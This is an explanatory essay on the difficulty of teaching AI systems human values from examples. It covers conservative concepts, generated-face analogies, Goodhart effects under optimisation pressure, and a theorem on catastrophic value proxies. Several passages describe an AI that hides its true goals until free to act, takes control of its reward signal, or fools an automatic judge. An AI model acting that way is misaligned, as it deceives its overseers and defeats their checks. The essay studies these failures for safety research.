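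By 2004 Hibbard had also revised the design. One set of learning processes would keep updating how the machine recognises humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognises. Another set would learn how to behave, with human happiness as the reward. Yudkowsky thought this would only lead the machine to mass-produce something that resembled programmers agreeing that hydrogen atoms are happy. The design is also partly circular, because the people the machine already recognises as human help determine whom it recognises next, so anyone it wrongly leaves out has no say in correcting the mistake.

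### Boundaries that depend on what people value

Yudkowsky argues that no set of old examples could settle who counts as a living person. He uses the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Suppose a machine had learned to tell the living from the dead from examples of people in ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that divided Schiavo's family played no part in how anyone labelled the examples, and the machine could not learn those considerations from the labels.

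Yudkowsky calls a category *unnatural* if its boundary depends sensitively on someone's values. In *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin similarly argues that scholars cannot agree on what a person is because the values they bring to the question determine their criteria. If she is right, more information about brains would not by itself end the disagreement.

But a category can depend on values and still be learnable. No botanical feature separates weeds from other plants, for example, and a dandelion is a weed on a lawn but a crop to someone who grows salad. Yet once a learner knows that a gardener wants to protect her lettuces, it can observe which plants choke them. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* draws a similar distinction between caring about how well a model predicts particular facts and caring about what the model itself looks like.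 People with different values may want to predict different facts, but they can't choose what the facts are. Personhood is difficult because people disagree about which facts matter, so a learner has no agreed test to apply.

Value-dependent boundaries also give some support to the claim that value falls steeply just outside a concept. If people draw a line to separate what they care about from what they don't, we should expect value to drop sharply at that line. But some lines, such as the voting age, are drawn only for convenience, so each concept has to be examined separately.

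### Whether different learners find the same concepts

The counting argument shows that a huge number of concepts fit the same labels, but real learners do not choose among them at random. The researcher John Wentworth thinks they mostly choose the same ones. His *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which he set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), starts from the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away from the system. A gas consists of a vast number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict most of its effects from a few quantities such as its temperature. Wentworth also claims that humans, machines and many other kinds of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, because those are the useful ones.

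AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* explains why AI systems would be easier to align with human aims if the hypothesis were true. If advanced systems share human concepts, people have a better chance of understanding their internal workings and perhaps of editing their goals. In the best case, human values, or a simpler target such as niceness, would themselves be natural abstractions. The hypothesis alone does not imply this. A machine could share human concepts of a child, a promise and pain and still have no concept that matches human judgements about how to weigh them against each other.

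*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, defends a weaker view by comparing learning with evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because both need to move quickly through water. But both also have a spine, and octopuses, which hunt in the same seas without one, look nothing like sharks. Learners may likewise arrive at the same concept because they have similar surroundings, tasks and designs, and their concepts may diverge if any of these changes.

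The essay's main evidence comes from image classifiers, which agree with people on ordinary photographs. But a search can find a tiny change to a photograph of an apple that makes an ordinary classifier confidently label it a toaster, while people barely notice the change and still see an apple. The classifier's concept of an apple and people's concept are the same for practical purposes until someone looks for a difference. Fort and colleagues reduced this problem by training classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and requiring the classification to stay the same across them. Misleading these classifiers took changes that people could understand. For instance, the search turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and making the white parts into snow, and it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes.

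These results are evidence against a simple version of either view. The ordinary classifiers had learned concepts that matched human ones only over a limited range, as Yudkowsky would expect. But a change in design brought the concepts much closer to human ones without anyone listing the ways they might go wrong. It is unknown whether a comparable change exists for moral concepts, and viewing the same picture at a lower resolution has no obvious moral counterpart.

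The essay leaves open whether language models have learned a natural concept of goodness or one that matches the human concept only under present conditions. One commenter guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction in general, but thought it might be one for a system whose task is to predict humans. Another argued that moral instincts are adaptations to life as an intelligent social primate, which would make ideas like "good" common to human cultures but not necessarily to other species. On that view, a machine that learns mainly from people is more likely than an alien to learn the human concept.

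*An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems converge on a picture of the world at human scale, as human instruments and theories present it, rather than on an objective list of what exists. That picture may be just what a system needs to learn human values, but it causes trouble when the system acts at a scale the picture does not cover, as it would in building smiles from molecules.

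### Agreement on ordinary and unusual cases

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024) tests whether machines learn human values better when they represent the world as people do. The researchers predicted from theory that they would, and found support for this when agents learned human judgements of morality, and again for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. This suggests that designers can help a system learn values by improving the concepts it starts with. The results do not show whether the remaining disagreements between agents and people are mild and spread evenly over all cases, or serious and near the boundary.

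An average agreement rate also cannot show whether disagreement grows towards the boundary. Suppose that 95% of the cases in a test are clear and that a model agrees with people on 99% of those. The other 5% are borderline, and there it agrees with people only 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Its overall agreement is still almost 97%, so researchers have to report the borderline cases separately.

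They also need to know how often people agree with each other. If 60% of people would call some act a betrayal and 40% would not, two people picked at random give the same answer only 52% of the time. A model that disagrees with individual people on 48% of such cases does as well as another person would. More disagreement near the boundary is therefore normal, and is a sign of a faulty concept only when it exceeds the disagreement among people.

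Moral dilemmas that divide people may also be the wrong place to look for the most dangerous errors. Almost nobody would think a molecular smiley was as good as a happy person. The case is easy for people but near the boundary for the machine, because the smiley has the features the machine learned to detect. A test of this danger would need examples that a model accepts and almost everyone rejects. A collection of ordinary dilemmas is unlikely to contain many, so researchers would have to search for them, as they do for images that fool a classifier.

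### Making only typical burritos

A designer could have the system stay well inside the true boundary of a concept instead of trying to learn that boundary exactly. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a conservative concept as a simple rule that accepts as few things as possible while still covering the known good examples. In its first example, a teacher says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. Narrower rules also fit, but they accept fewer new numbers.

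| Rule | Numbers accepted | New numbers allowed | Mistakes if the teacher meant "prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 5 | 9 and 15 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 3 | None |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0 | None |

The burrito problem is a practical version of the same game. Designers show a system five burritos and five other things, and ask it to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule may not exclude poison. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might then use ricin, or radioactive iodine if they also added a ricin example. They would have to think of every danger. A conservative system instead learns a rule that stays close to the positive examples. None of the five burritos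 contains poison, so this rule could exclude poisons that the designers never thought of.

One participant on Arbital suggested that an ordinary classifier would do the same if its training penalised false positives heavily, for example a hundred times as much as false negatives. But training can only penalise mistakes on examples in the training set. If the set contains no poisoned burritos, a classifier that would accept them is not penalised for it, however large the multiplier. Yudkowsky wants conservatism because the examples may be ambiguous in ways that the designers have not noticed.

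Arbital extends the idea from products to plans. A conservative planner would make a burrito the way people usually do, by buying ingredients and cooking them, rather than by building a nanomachine to assemble one. If an unusual step seemed much better than the alternatives, the system could flag it and ask the user to check. This protects against dangerous methods as well as dangerous burritos, provided the user can recognise a dangerous step.

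A conservative system trained on smiles might accept only the smiles of real people who feel pleasure, and produce them only by familiar means. Arbital's example is giving people existing drugs such as heroin. This is closer to what Hibbard wanted than a galaxy of smileys, but it is still terrible. Conservatism works better for burritos because a typical burrito is good to have, even if it isn't the best possible. Conservatism can keep a system near its examples, but the examples must already contain what people want.

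### What counts as typical

Taylor and colleagues (2016) discuss the same problem by imagining a system that has seen detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. They want it to make an average screwdriver, not a tiny one that is cheaper to produce and still fits a simple definition. But if its concept is as narrow as possible, it will accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen. It cannot copy any of those to the full precision of the scan, so it will report that it cannot make a screwdriver.

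A less extreme concept can still rule out nearly everything useful. Suppose a system measures 100 independent features of a burrito and accepts it only if each feature falls within the range that covers the middle 95% of real burritos. A real burrito then has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 0.6%. If each range is widened to cover 99.9%, about 90% of real burritos pass, but so do objects that are unusual in many respects at once. Nearly every real object is unusual in some way, so the designers have to decide which ways matter.

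That decision is hard to make without already knowing what people value. The exact shade of paint on a screwdriver's handle does not matter, but Taylor and colleagues point out that a system without access to the original paints could never make a screwdriver that a good enough critic would mistake for one of the originals. If the designers tell the system to ignore small differences in composition, it can use other paint. The same instruction for burritos might lead it to ignore a tiny amount of botulinum toxin, which barely changes the composition but could kill the person who eats it.

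The features must also describe the object itself, not just how it looks to a sensor, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in photographs. Taylor and colleagues consider a system that must put a sandwich in a room. It could instead hold a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and put a rock of the right weight on the scale. They suggest that the system could choose features that help predict its later observations. Those features would distinguish the picture from a sandwich, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. But this fails if the system connects its sensors to a simulation that imitates a real sandwich whatever the system does next. Taylor and colleagues think the features might then have to account for how the state came about, and they say the approach needs more work.

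Even a well-chosen conservative concept may include a few dangerous things, and a powerful maximiser would search for the accepted burrito that scores highest on some further criterion, such as cheapness. Arbital acknowledges this risk. Another precaution, which Taylor and colleagues treat separately, is to search less hard. Quantilizers attempt this by choosing at random among the better options.

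The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposed replacing the tight boundary with uncertainty about what "burrito" means. The system would consider many possible definitions and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, instead of whatever is most burrito-like. Suppose that, after training on stale burritos labelled bad and fresh ones labelled good, it gives a 90% chance to the definition "the fresher the better" and a 10% chance to "fresh, but within the normal range". An ordinary fresh burrito satisfies both definitions, while an unnaturally fresh one satisfies only the first, so the system makes the ordinary one. Yudkowsky replied that this works only if the system's definitions include one in which a burrito can be too fresh. He also worried that the system might learn to predict human judgement and then produce a weird object that makes people feel certain it is a burrito.

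In another comment from the same month, Christiano argued that designers may not need to build in conservatism. Suppose they have a reliable judge of burritos and reward the system whenever the judge approves. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the system can earn high rewards by learning it and making only burritos that fit it. Christiano thought the judge could be thorough. If it checks only 1% of the burritos, it can spend fifty times as many resources on each as the system spent making it, and the total resources used rise by only half. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the system took control of the reward signal, or used a poison that the judge's makers did not know about. They disagreed mainly about whether a judge only somewhat more powerful than the system would be good enough. Christiano thought it probably would be, but he was not certain.

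### When the task calls for something new

None of this helps much when people want something that has never existed. A system that makes only typical medicines will not cure a disease that no typical medicine cures. To find a cure, it can either move away from its examples on its own, which brings back the original danger, or propose the unusual step and wait for someone to approve it. Waiting for approval is safer but slower, and it depends on users being able to judge something they have never seen.

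Researcher Stuart Armstrong works on how a system might sensibly extend a concept to situations unlike those where it learned the concept, which he calls *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, gives the examples of a new combination of sausage and bread, which may or may not be a hot dog, and the concept of mass after the discovery of special relativity.

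A concept may be extended to unfamiliar cases in more than one reasonable way. Physicists, for example, can define mass so that it stays the same at every speed or so that it increases with speed. At the speed of an airliner the two definitions differ by less than one part in a trillion, so a learner could not have told from ordinary measurements which one people meant. At 99% of the speed of light they differ by a factor of about seven. Physicists lose nothing by choosing either definition, as long as they adjust their equations to match. The two sides in the Schiavo case had also agreed about who was a living person in nearly every case they had met, but they disagreed about Schiavo, and one answer meant ending her life support. A conservative system that had learned from ancient Greek examples could at best have flagged her case as unusual and referred it back to people.

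## Computer-generated human faces

Image generators also learn from examples. Without being given a definition of a face, a program trained on a large collection of photographs can produce pictures of people who never existed, most of whom look entirely normal. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, takes this success as a reason to worry less about learned values. She makes the comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), as part of a long list of gaps she sees in the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI.

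### Faces without noses

Grace objects to examples like the one in *Value is Fragile* of a mind that has every human value except boredom. These examples show that a future can go badly when one component of value is missing entirely. She finds "fragile" a strange word for this, because the effect of removing a whole component implies little about the effect of smaller errors. One could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet programs that learn from many faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace reproduces eight pictures, without picking out the best, from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces. She says that almost none of the site's faces has anything blatantly wrong with its shape. She remembers one that was neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures very rare if they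 cared to.

Grace thinks the two kinds of mistake come from different methods. Someone writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. She suspects that in 2009 writing values down seemed closer to what AI designers would do, and that people kept the conclusion after deep learning had changed the method.

Grace also puts the argument more generally. Let d be the distance between the values a system learns and the human-like values its makers tried to teach it. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that d is too large, not just above zero, and nobody knows how large is too large. Grace knows of two things that could increase d. A system sees a finite number of examples, so what it learns will not fit the true values exactly, though this error shrinks with more data. Training might also accidentally produce a system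 with quite different goals, which understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act. In that case d could be almost anything, and accurate generated faces would not be evidence that it is small. But if developers avoid producing such a system, Grace thinks it plausible that d is very small.

She then asks what a disastrous near miss would look like. It would have to be close enough to human values to survive a lot of training, yet be "an absolute disaster" once a system acted on it. She suggests that a system might have a slightly different concept of justice, or put a little too much value on satisfaction relative to joy. Or it might see how often people leave things as they are, conclude that they want no change, and crush every effort to improve the world. The first two errors hardly sound catastrophic. The third would be, but anyone who has read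 much human writing has plenty of evidence against it.

One proxy from the novelty example, the plain sum of pleasure, knowledge and novelty with a 1% bonus for pleasure, comes closer to meeting her challenge. It led the machine to put nearly everything into pleasure. Whether training would rule it out depends on the examples. If they all show lives with similar amounts of each good, the plain sum ranks them in nearly the same order as the correct formula, the sum of logarithms, so training does little to favor the correct one. A few examples of lives full of pleasure and empty of everything else, labelled by people who would hate to live them, would expose the mistake. More data reduces d only if it covers cases that the candidate values rank differently.

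### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally facelike image looks human". Generated portraits are typical faces, but Soares wanted to see the image that a network scores as most facelike, because he expects a powerful AI system to search for the future that scores highest on its learned concept of value.

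This demand is ambiguous because the website used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator scores pictures by how likely they are to be real photographs. During training, the discriminator learns to tell real photographs from the generator's pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator scores highly. After training, the generator can produce faces without the discriminator.

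One commenter interpreted the most face-like image as the one the generator makes from its most probable input, with all the random numbers set to zero. The commenter tried this on StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known GAN, and got a normal face. This modestly supports Grace's position. StyleGAN2 takes 512 random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical input lies about 22.6 units from zero, and the generator would almost never receive the all-zero input by chance.

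Soares's defenders had the discriminator in mind, and several of them predicted that searching for the picture it rates highest would produce something horrifying, though they did not report trying it. They considered this the relevant test because an AI system that aims at good outcomes needs something to score them, as the discriminator scores pictures. One defender compared the problem to writing an essay. The most probable essay under a model of human essays is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable judge of quality, and a program that writes typical essays does not provide one.

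Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein made a similar argument in a detailed reply to Grace in October 2022. They accept that an error of at most ε at every state does little harm, but they expect a learned value function to be close to perfect in situations people understand easily and completely wrong in some others. They think generated faces show only that a program can produce more of what it has already seen. People will want AI systems to do some things better than any human ever has, and there are no examples of that to imitate. The obvious alternative is to optimise against a discriminator, but they say current discriminators are not robust to this.

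Supporters of the analogy answered that people sample from image generators rather than using them in this way. Sampling works because the generator has learned the whole distribution of realistic pictures, which contains far more information than the boundary of the word "face". A generator can also combine sampling with a score. *Diffusion models*, for example, start from noise and remove it step by step, and a classifier can steer each step towards pictures that match a request. One supporter suggested that an AI system could plan in the same way, using a model of realistic futures with a gentle push towards good ones. There is already some evidence about how hard one can push, since planners of this kind produce higher-scoring but less realistic plans when the score has more weight.

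Staying close to the familiar also has a drawback, though a small one for faces, since ordinary photographs are full of them. One critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces, then steered towards faces with a classifier, would produce nightmarish results. The same critic thinks most good futures would seem weird to people today. If so, a system that keeps to typical futures will miss them, just as a system that makes only typical medicines will miss new cures.

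### Judging a face and judging a future

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed Grace's argument in a recorded conversation the same month. Fernandez liked the argument and Erdil did not, but Fernandez was more pessimistic about AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 60 or 70%, perhaps higher, while Erdil was less worried than Grace.

Fernandez holds that people can judge pictures of faces almost flawlessly, since a picture that looks like a human face to everyone has succeeded. A plan, however, can look excellent to everyone who checks it and still be terrible. He concludes that Grace's argument moves the problem from the complexity of human values to the difficulty of finding out what an AI system knows that its overseers do not. If a network could recognise valuable states of the world as well as this GAN recognises faces, he thinks the outcome would very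 likely not be that bad.

Erdil agrees that people judge faces better than plans, but he puts more weight on how much harm a mistake does. A bad face does almost none, and developers who see one can correct the generator. Current systems are good partly because of many such corrections. Where one mistake could be catastrophic, good average performance doesn't guarantee safety, because the mistake may come in an unfamiliar situation or, very rarely, in a familiar one. Erdil would not connect the GAN's understanding of faces to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser.

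Fernandez distinguishes human faces from good futures by whether people can detect an error, and Erdil by how much harm an error does and whether anyone can still correct it. Neither claims that value falls faster just outside "a good future" than just outside "a human face". Erdil comes closest when he says that changing human values a little and optimising the result very far will cause problems, but he blames the optimisation. He also expects most failures to stop short of a totally valueless world. In his typical case, some important human value gets distorted or overweighted, and the result is quite bad but not as bad as extinction. Fernandez expects AI systems to have goals that loosely resemble human ones, but thinks a universe maximised for those goals would be pretty horrible, though perhaps slightly more appealing than a dead one.

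They also disagree about small failure rates. Fernandez says he would be pretty happy if only one in a million runs of a superintelligent system were a mistake, since he had expected most runs to aim at a worthless future. Erdil would not be happy with that rate, because society will run many such systems on many problems. If AI systems make 1,000 irreversible decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster for ten years is about 2.6%. If they make one such decision a day, the chance is about 99.6%.

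Such low failure rates are also hard to establish by looking at samples. Erdil guesses that one or two faces in a million from the website would look very unrealistic. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, someone would have to inspect about three million faces without finding a bad one. Even if 31% of the faces were bad, a sample of eight would contain no bad ones about 5% of the time. Grace does not rely on those eight alone, but casual use of the site cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a million.

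Erdil dislikes using a single number such as d for the difference between two sets of values. Fernandez proposes defining d as how much worse, by your own standards, the universe would be if its whole state were chosen according to the AI system's values instead of yours. With this definition, a small d cannot cause a large loss, because d is the loss. The dispute is then about whether training can leave d large even when the system agrees with people on nearly every example, and the faces are evidence only about that agreement.

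Fernandez's premise also depends on what one asks about a face. People sometimes see faces in coffee stains or clouds, a phenomenon called *face pareidolia* that Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Seeing Faces in Things*. This barely weakens the premise, because someone who sees a face in a cloud still knows that it is a cloud. People do much worse at deciding whether a face belongs to a real person. They generally perform poorly at this and often rely on gut feeling, according to Ramaswamy and Chockler (2026) in *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*.

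Software does better than people, but not very well. Ramaswamy and Chockler report that even state-of-the-art detectors score below 0.9 on F1, which combines the share of synthetic images a detector catches with the share of images it flags that are in fact synthetic. On a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, a detector that calls everything synthetic scores 0.67. A score in the high 0.8s would therefore mean that software can often find differences between generated images and photographs that most people don't notice.

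These differences don't matter in a portrait that only has to look pleasant, but they do matter in a passport photograph, which has to show an actual traveller. A good future is more like the passport photograph in this respect, because it matters whether the people in it are as well off as they appear. An error that no human can see may still make a large difference to how well off they are.

### An agent that does not search for its own mistakes

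Soares's challenge assumes that a powerful agent will look for whatever its own concepts rate highest. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an agent does not have to do this. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well at school. In one version the child cares only about doing what she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, and in the other he cares about working hard and behaving well.

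While the child is young, both versions act much the same. As he grows cleverer, the child who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. He starts to work a little less and spend more time at the gym. When he is much cleverer, he discovers that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head to the left at 63 degrees, the rating jumps to 10 million from the usual 8 or 9. The child who cares about the work has no reason to look for such a plan, because it doesn't involve working hard.

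Turner concludes that it is a mistake to build a system in which one part proposes plans and another grades them, if the proposer's only goal is a high grade. Such a proposer searches for plans that the grader overrates. He points out that this happens whether the grader is supposed to judge human values, count diamonds or play noughts and crosses. If he is right, the complexity of human values does not cause the problem, and a more accurate copy of those values would not solve it.

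The underlying problem is the *optimizer's curse*: the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, as in regressional Goodhart. If all the options are equally good and the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution, the best-looking of three options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the best-looking of a thousand by 3.2, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. This effect is still mild, but it becomes severe when a few inputs produce enormous errors and the search is wide enough to reach them. Turner notes that he may sometimes pick badly when choosing among three research projects, but he does not expect a bad choice to kill him.

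Under Turner's proposal, the agent does not deliberately search for errors in its values, but the errors are still there. If the child who cares about hard work has a slightly wrong idea of what it is, he will act on that idea, and he may protect it from change as he grows up. Turner grants that the values of a superintelligent agent matter and that something else could go wrong. How much his proposal helps depends on how many plans the agent considers and where it gets them.

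Elsewhere in her list, Grace points out that exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do, so every real agent falls short of it, some by a long way. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, each of the form "if X, then Y", which together keep a house tidy. The machine would not discover strange new ways to tidy it, because nothing in the machine optimises for tidiness. She adds that if strong maximisers tend to cause even minor damage, their users have an economic reason to prefer something weaker.

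Jenner and Treutlein reply that this works only for easy tasks. If all of humanity has failed to achieve something, such as preventing every disease, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, do it in a new way. Others have argued that a maximising agent would beat a non-maximising one in a fair economic contest. Turner thinks the reverse is true, because a maximiser wastes effort defending its value function against its own search.

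The purpose of a search also affects how likely it is to find flaws. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a powerful AI system is more likely to exploit a learned helper used to train or check it if the helper's output is the system's training signal, or if the system understands its own situation. The system is less likely to do so if its goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the system for hidden goals.

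### Turning up the pressure

Searches against image classifiers mostly support Soares. The apple that a classifier labelled a toaster is a typical case, and the number of pixels is part of the explanation. A colour picture 256 pixels on a side consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a positive or negative weight of the same size and adds up the results. Changing every number by the same tiny amount in random directions has little effect on the score, because most of the changes cancel out. If each direction is instead chosen to raise the score, the effects add up, and the score moves about 443 times as far as it typically would with random changes. A picture that looks unchanged to a person can therefore get a very different score.

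Other learned systems have the same weakness. According to a talk Erdil described, the naive way to design a protein is to train a network to predict a property of proteins and then search for the protein with the highest prediction, but this search returns garbage. Researchers have also trained programs to attack superhuman Go programs, and the attackers win reliably, though Go programs that did more search were harder to exploit.

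Neuroscientists have run a comparable search on living brains. They recorded from cells in monkeys that respond strongly to faces, while a computer evolved pictures to excite those cells as much as possible. The evolved pictures excited the cells about as much as real faces did, but people did not find them very face-like. Among ordinary pictures, a stronger response went with a more face-like picture. This relationship did not hold among the evolved pictures, as in extremal Goodhart. Monkeys recognise faces well, so an animal can evidently have detectors with absurd maxima and still act sensibly, as long as nothing searches for those maxima. This supports Turner's view of agents, but it also shows that Soares was right to expect absurd maxima.

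The recognisable mountains and dinosaurs generated from Fort and colleagues' classifiers suggest that better training can make such images less absurd. It may be possible to meet Soares's challenge, at least for pictures.

Developers now deliberately put image generators under this kind of pressure. They score a finished generator's pictures with a network that predicts which ones people will like, then adjust the generator to raise the score. Many add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. In the ideal case, the tuned generator produces a picture x with probability proportional to p₀(x) × exp(λr(x)), where p₀(x) is the original probability, r(x) is the score and λ is the optimisation pressure, which is zero for ordinary sampling.

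An invented example shows how a very rare error can dominate the results. Suppose that one picture in a million is broken. For every other picture, the score equals the true quality, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Broken pictures have a true quality of −3, worse than 99.9% of ordinary pictures, but the scoring network gives them a 10.

| Pressure (λ) | Share of broken pictures | Average score | Average true quality |
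|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.013% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| 1.25 | 11% | 2.21 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 51% | 5.88 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 9.88 | −2.92 |

Someone who looked at a thousand pictures from the original generator would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Tuning improves the pictures up to a pressure of about 1, but at a pressure of 2 nearly every picture is broken. Anyone watching the score up to a pressure of 1 would expect more pressure to improve the pictures further. The damage also depends on how bad a broken picture is. If its true quality were 0, the same as an average picture from the original generator, the average quality at a pressure of 2 would be 0.03, so the developers would have wasted their work but done no harm.

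Real generators have failed in similar ways. In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, rewarded a generator for making pictures that are hard to compress, and it ended up producing noise. They also asked for pictures of particular numbers of animals and used an automatic judge to check the count. The generator began writing something resembling the number into the picture, which fooled the judge.

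The penalty for moving away from the original can prevent much of this. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, raised one generator's accuracy from 63% to 95% on a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers and places. Its developers saw little loss of quality or variety. Without the penalty, picture quality fell or, when the score measured human preference, the pictures became more alike. Considerable optimization pressure can therefore be safe, but here the developers could look at the pictures and adjust the penalty before anyone relied on the result.

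### How much a near miss costs

Even someone who carefully checks generated faces one at a time can miss an omission. GANs are prone to *mode collapse*, in which the generator keeps producing the same few pictures. Each picture may be flawless, so the fault is visible only across many of them. Yudkowsky's future without boredom has the same fault, because each moment in it is excellent but the moments repeat. Grace's eight faces are some evidence against collapse if they all differ, and engineers can check further by comparing large sets of generated pictures with large sets of photographs. To check a planned future in a similar way, a judge would have to look at the whole of it.

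Typical faces are also a poor test of whether two concepts of a face are the same, because almost any good model handles them well. Researchers who study face perception have therefore looked for pairs of faces to which their models gave different similarity scores. They showed these pairs and some random ones to 864 people. The models that matched people's judgments most consistently had learned to identify faces, classify objects or work out the three-dimensional scene behind a picture. Models trained on natural images usually did better than those trained on synthetic ones.

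None of this shows how steeply value falls at the edge of a concept, and for faces it may fall very steeply. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like human figures more as they become more lifelike, until the figures look almost human and people suddenly find them disturbing. This dip is the "uncanny valley" in Ramaswamy and Chockler's title. If Mori is right, an almost human face can be less pleasant to look at than a cartoon. Generated faces still succeed because a good generator now seldom makes errors large enough to put a face in the valley.

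This makes the analogy better evidence about the size of errors than some critics allow. With enough examples, a system can learn a complicated concept with a steep edge so well that its typical outputs are nearly always good, and it is unlikely to leave out a component that almost every example contains. But this success gives no reason to think that the edge of "a good future" is gentle, and it doesn't show what happens when a system searches for the best future it can find instead of producing a typical one. The tuned generators are a closer comparison for that kind of search than the original portraits, and they did well when their developers limited the optimization pressure and could see the mistakes.

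## A value function that is wrong about one state

With the tuned image generator, one broken picture in a million was enough to ruin the results once the pressure was strong. Cross and colleagues study the extreme case, a value function that is right about every state of the world except one.

The smallest example is a railway junction. Two trains approach it, and an AI agent controls two switches, each of which either lets a train go straight or makes it turn. The railway's operators would most like both trains to go straight, because unnecessary turns slow the trains down. If both trains turn, they collide.

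| Switches | Value to the humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four states, and if the crash were impossible it would choose as they would. But the crash is possible and the agent rates it highest, so if it maximises its value function, it will crash the trains. This does not contradict the rule that an agent whose error is at most ε at every state loses at most 2ε of value, because this agent's single error is as large as the scale allows.

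### Optimisers and catastrophes in symbols

The human value function is f, the agent's is g, and p is a starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. An optimiser Ω takes p, g and a power k ≥ 0, and returns a new distribution Ωₖ(g, p). Cross and colleagues require that Ω₀(g, p) = p, so that zero power changes nothing, and that the average of g under the new distribution never falls as k rises. As k grows without limit, the probability that a state x drawn from Ωₖ(g, p) has g(x) > M must approach 1 for every M below the highest value of g.

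A *Boltzmann optimiser*, for example, follows the same rule as the ideal tuned image generator, with g as the score and k as the pressure. If the junction's four states start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. The average human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.006.

The agent's value function g is *η-catastrophic* for f if

lim sup E[f(x)] ≤ η as k → ∞, with x drawn from Ωₖ(g, p),

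for every optimiser and every starting distribution. In words, however the agent searches and wherever it starts, enough power eventually brings the average human value down to η or below, apart from an excess that shrinks to nothing. If η is the lowest value that f can take, g is simply *catastrophic*.

This definition requires g to fail under every optimiser. If the agent rated the crash and the best state equally, g would not count as catastrophic, since some optimisers would settle on the best state. The outcome must also be the worst state available, but that state need not be very bad. On a toy railway where the worst possible outcome is a short delay, a value function that always produces the delay is catastrophic too.

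### How much error a finite world allows

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who cannot make g equal to f but can limit how often the two differ. The researchers choose an error rate β, accept any g that disagrees with f on at most that share of the states, and want to know how small β must be to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

Theorem 4.1 applies to a finite set of states X when humans value some states more than others but consider none perfect, so f is always below 1. A catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. One such proxy, g, equals f everywhere except at the worst state, where g is 1, so the worst state gets the highest score. If β is below 1/|X|, the test allows no errors, so only f itself passes.

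This means that an allowed error rate of 25% is enough for a crash at the junction. A railway with 20 switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, so the allowed rate must be below one in a million to rule out a crash. Checking every state at one per second would take 12 days, and for 40 switches it would take about 35,000 years. A random sample of 1,000 states from the 20-switch railway has less than one chance in a thousand of including the one the agent gets wrong.

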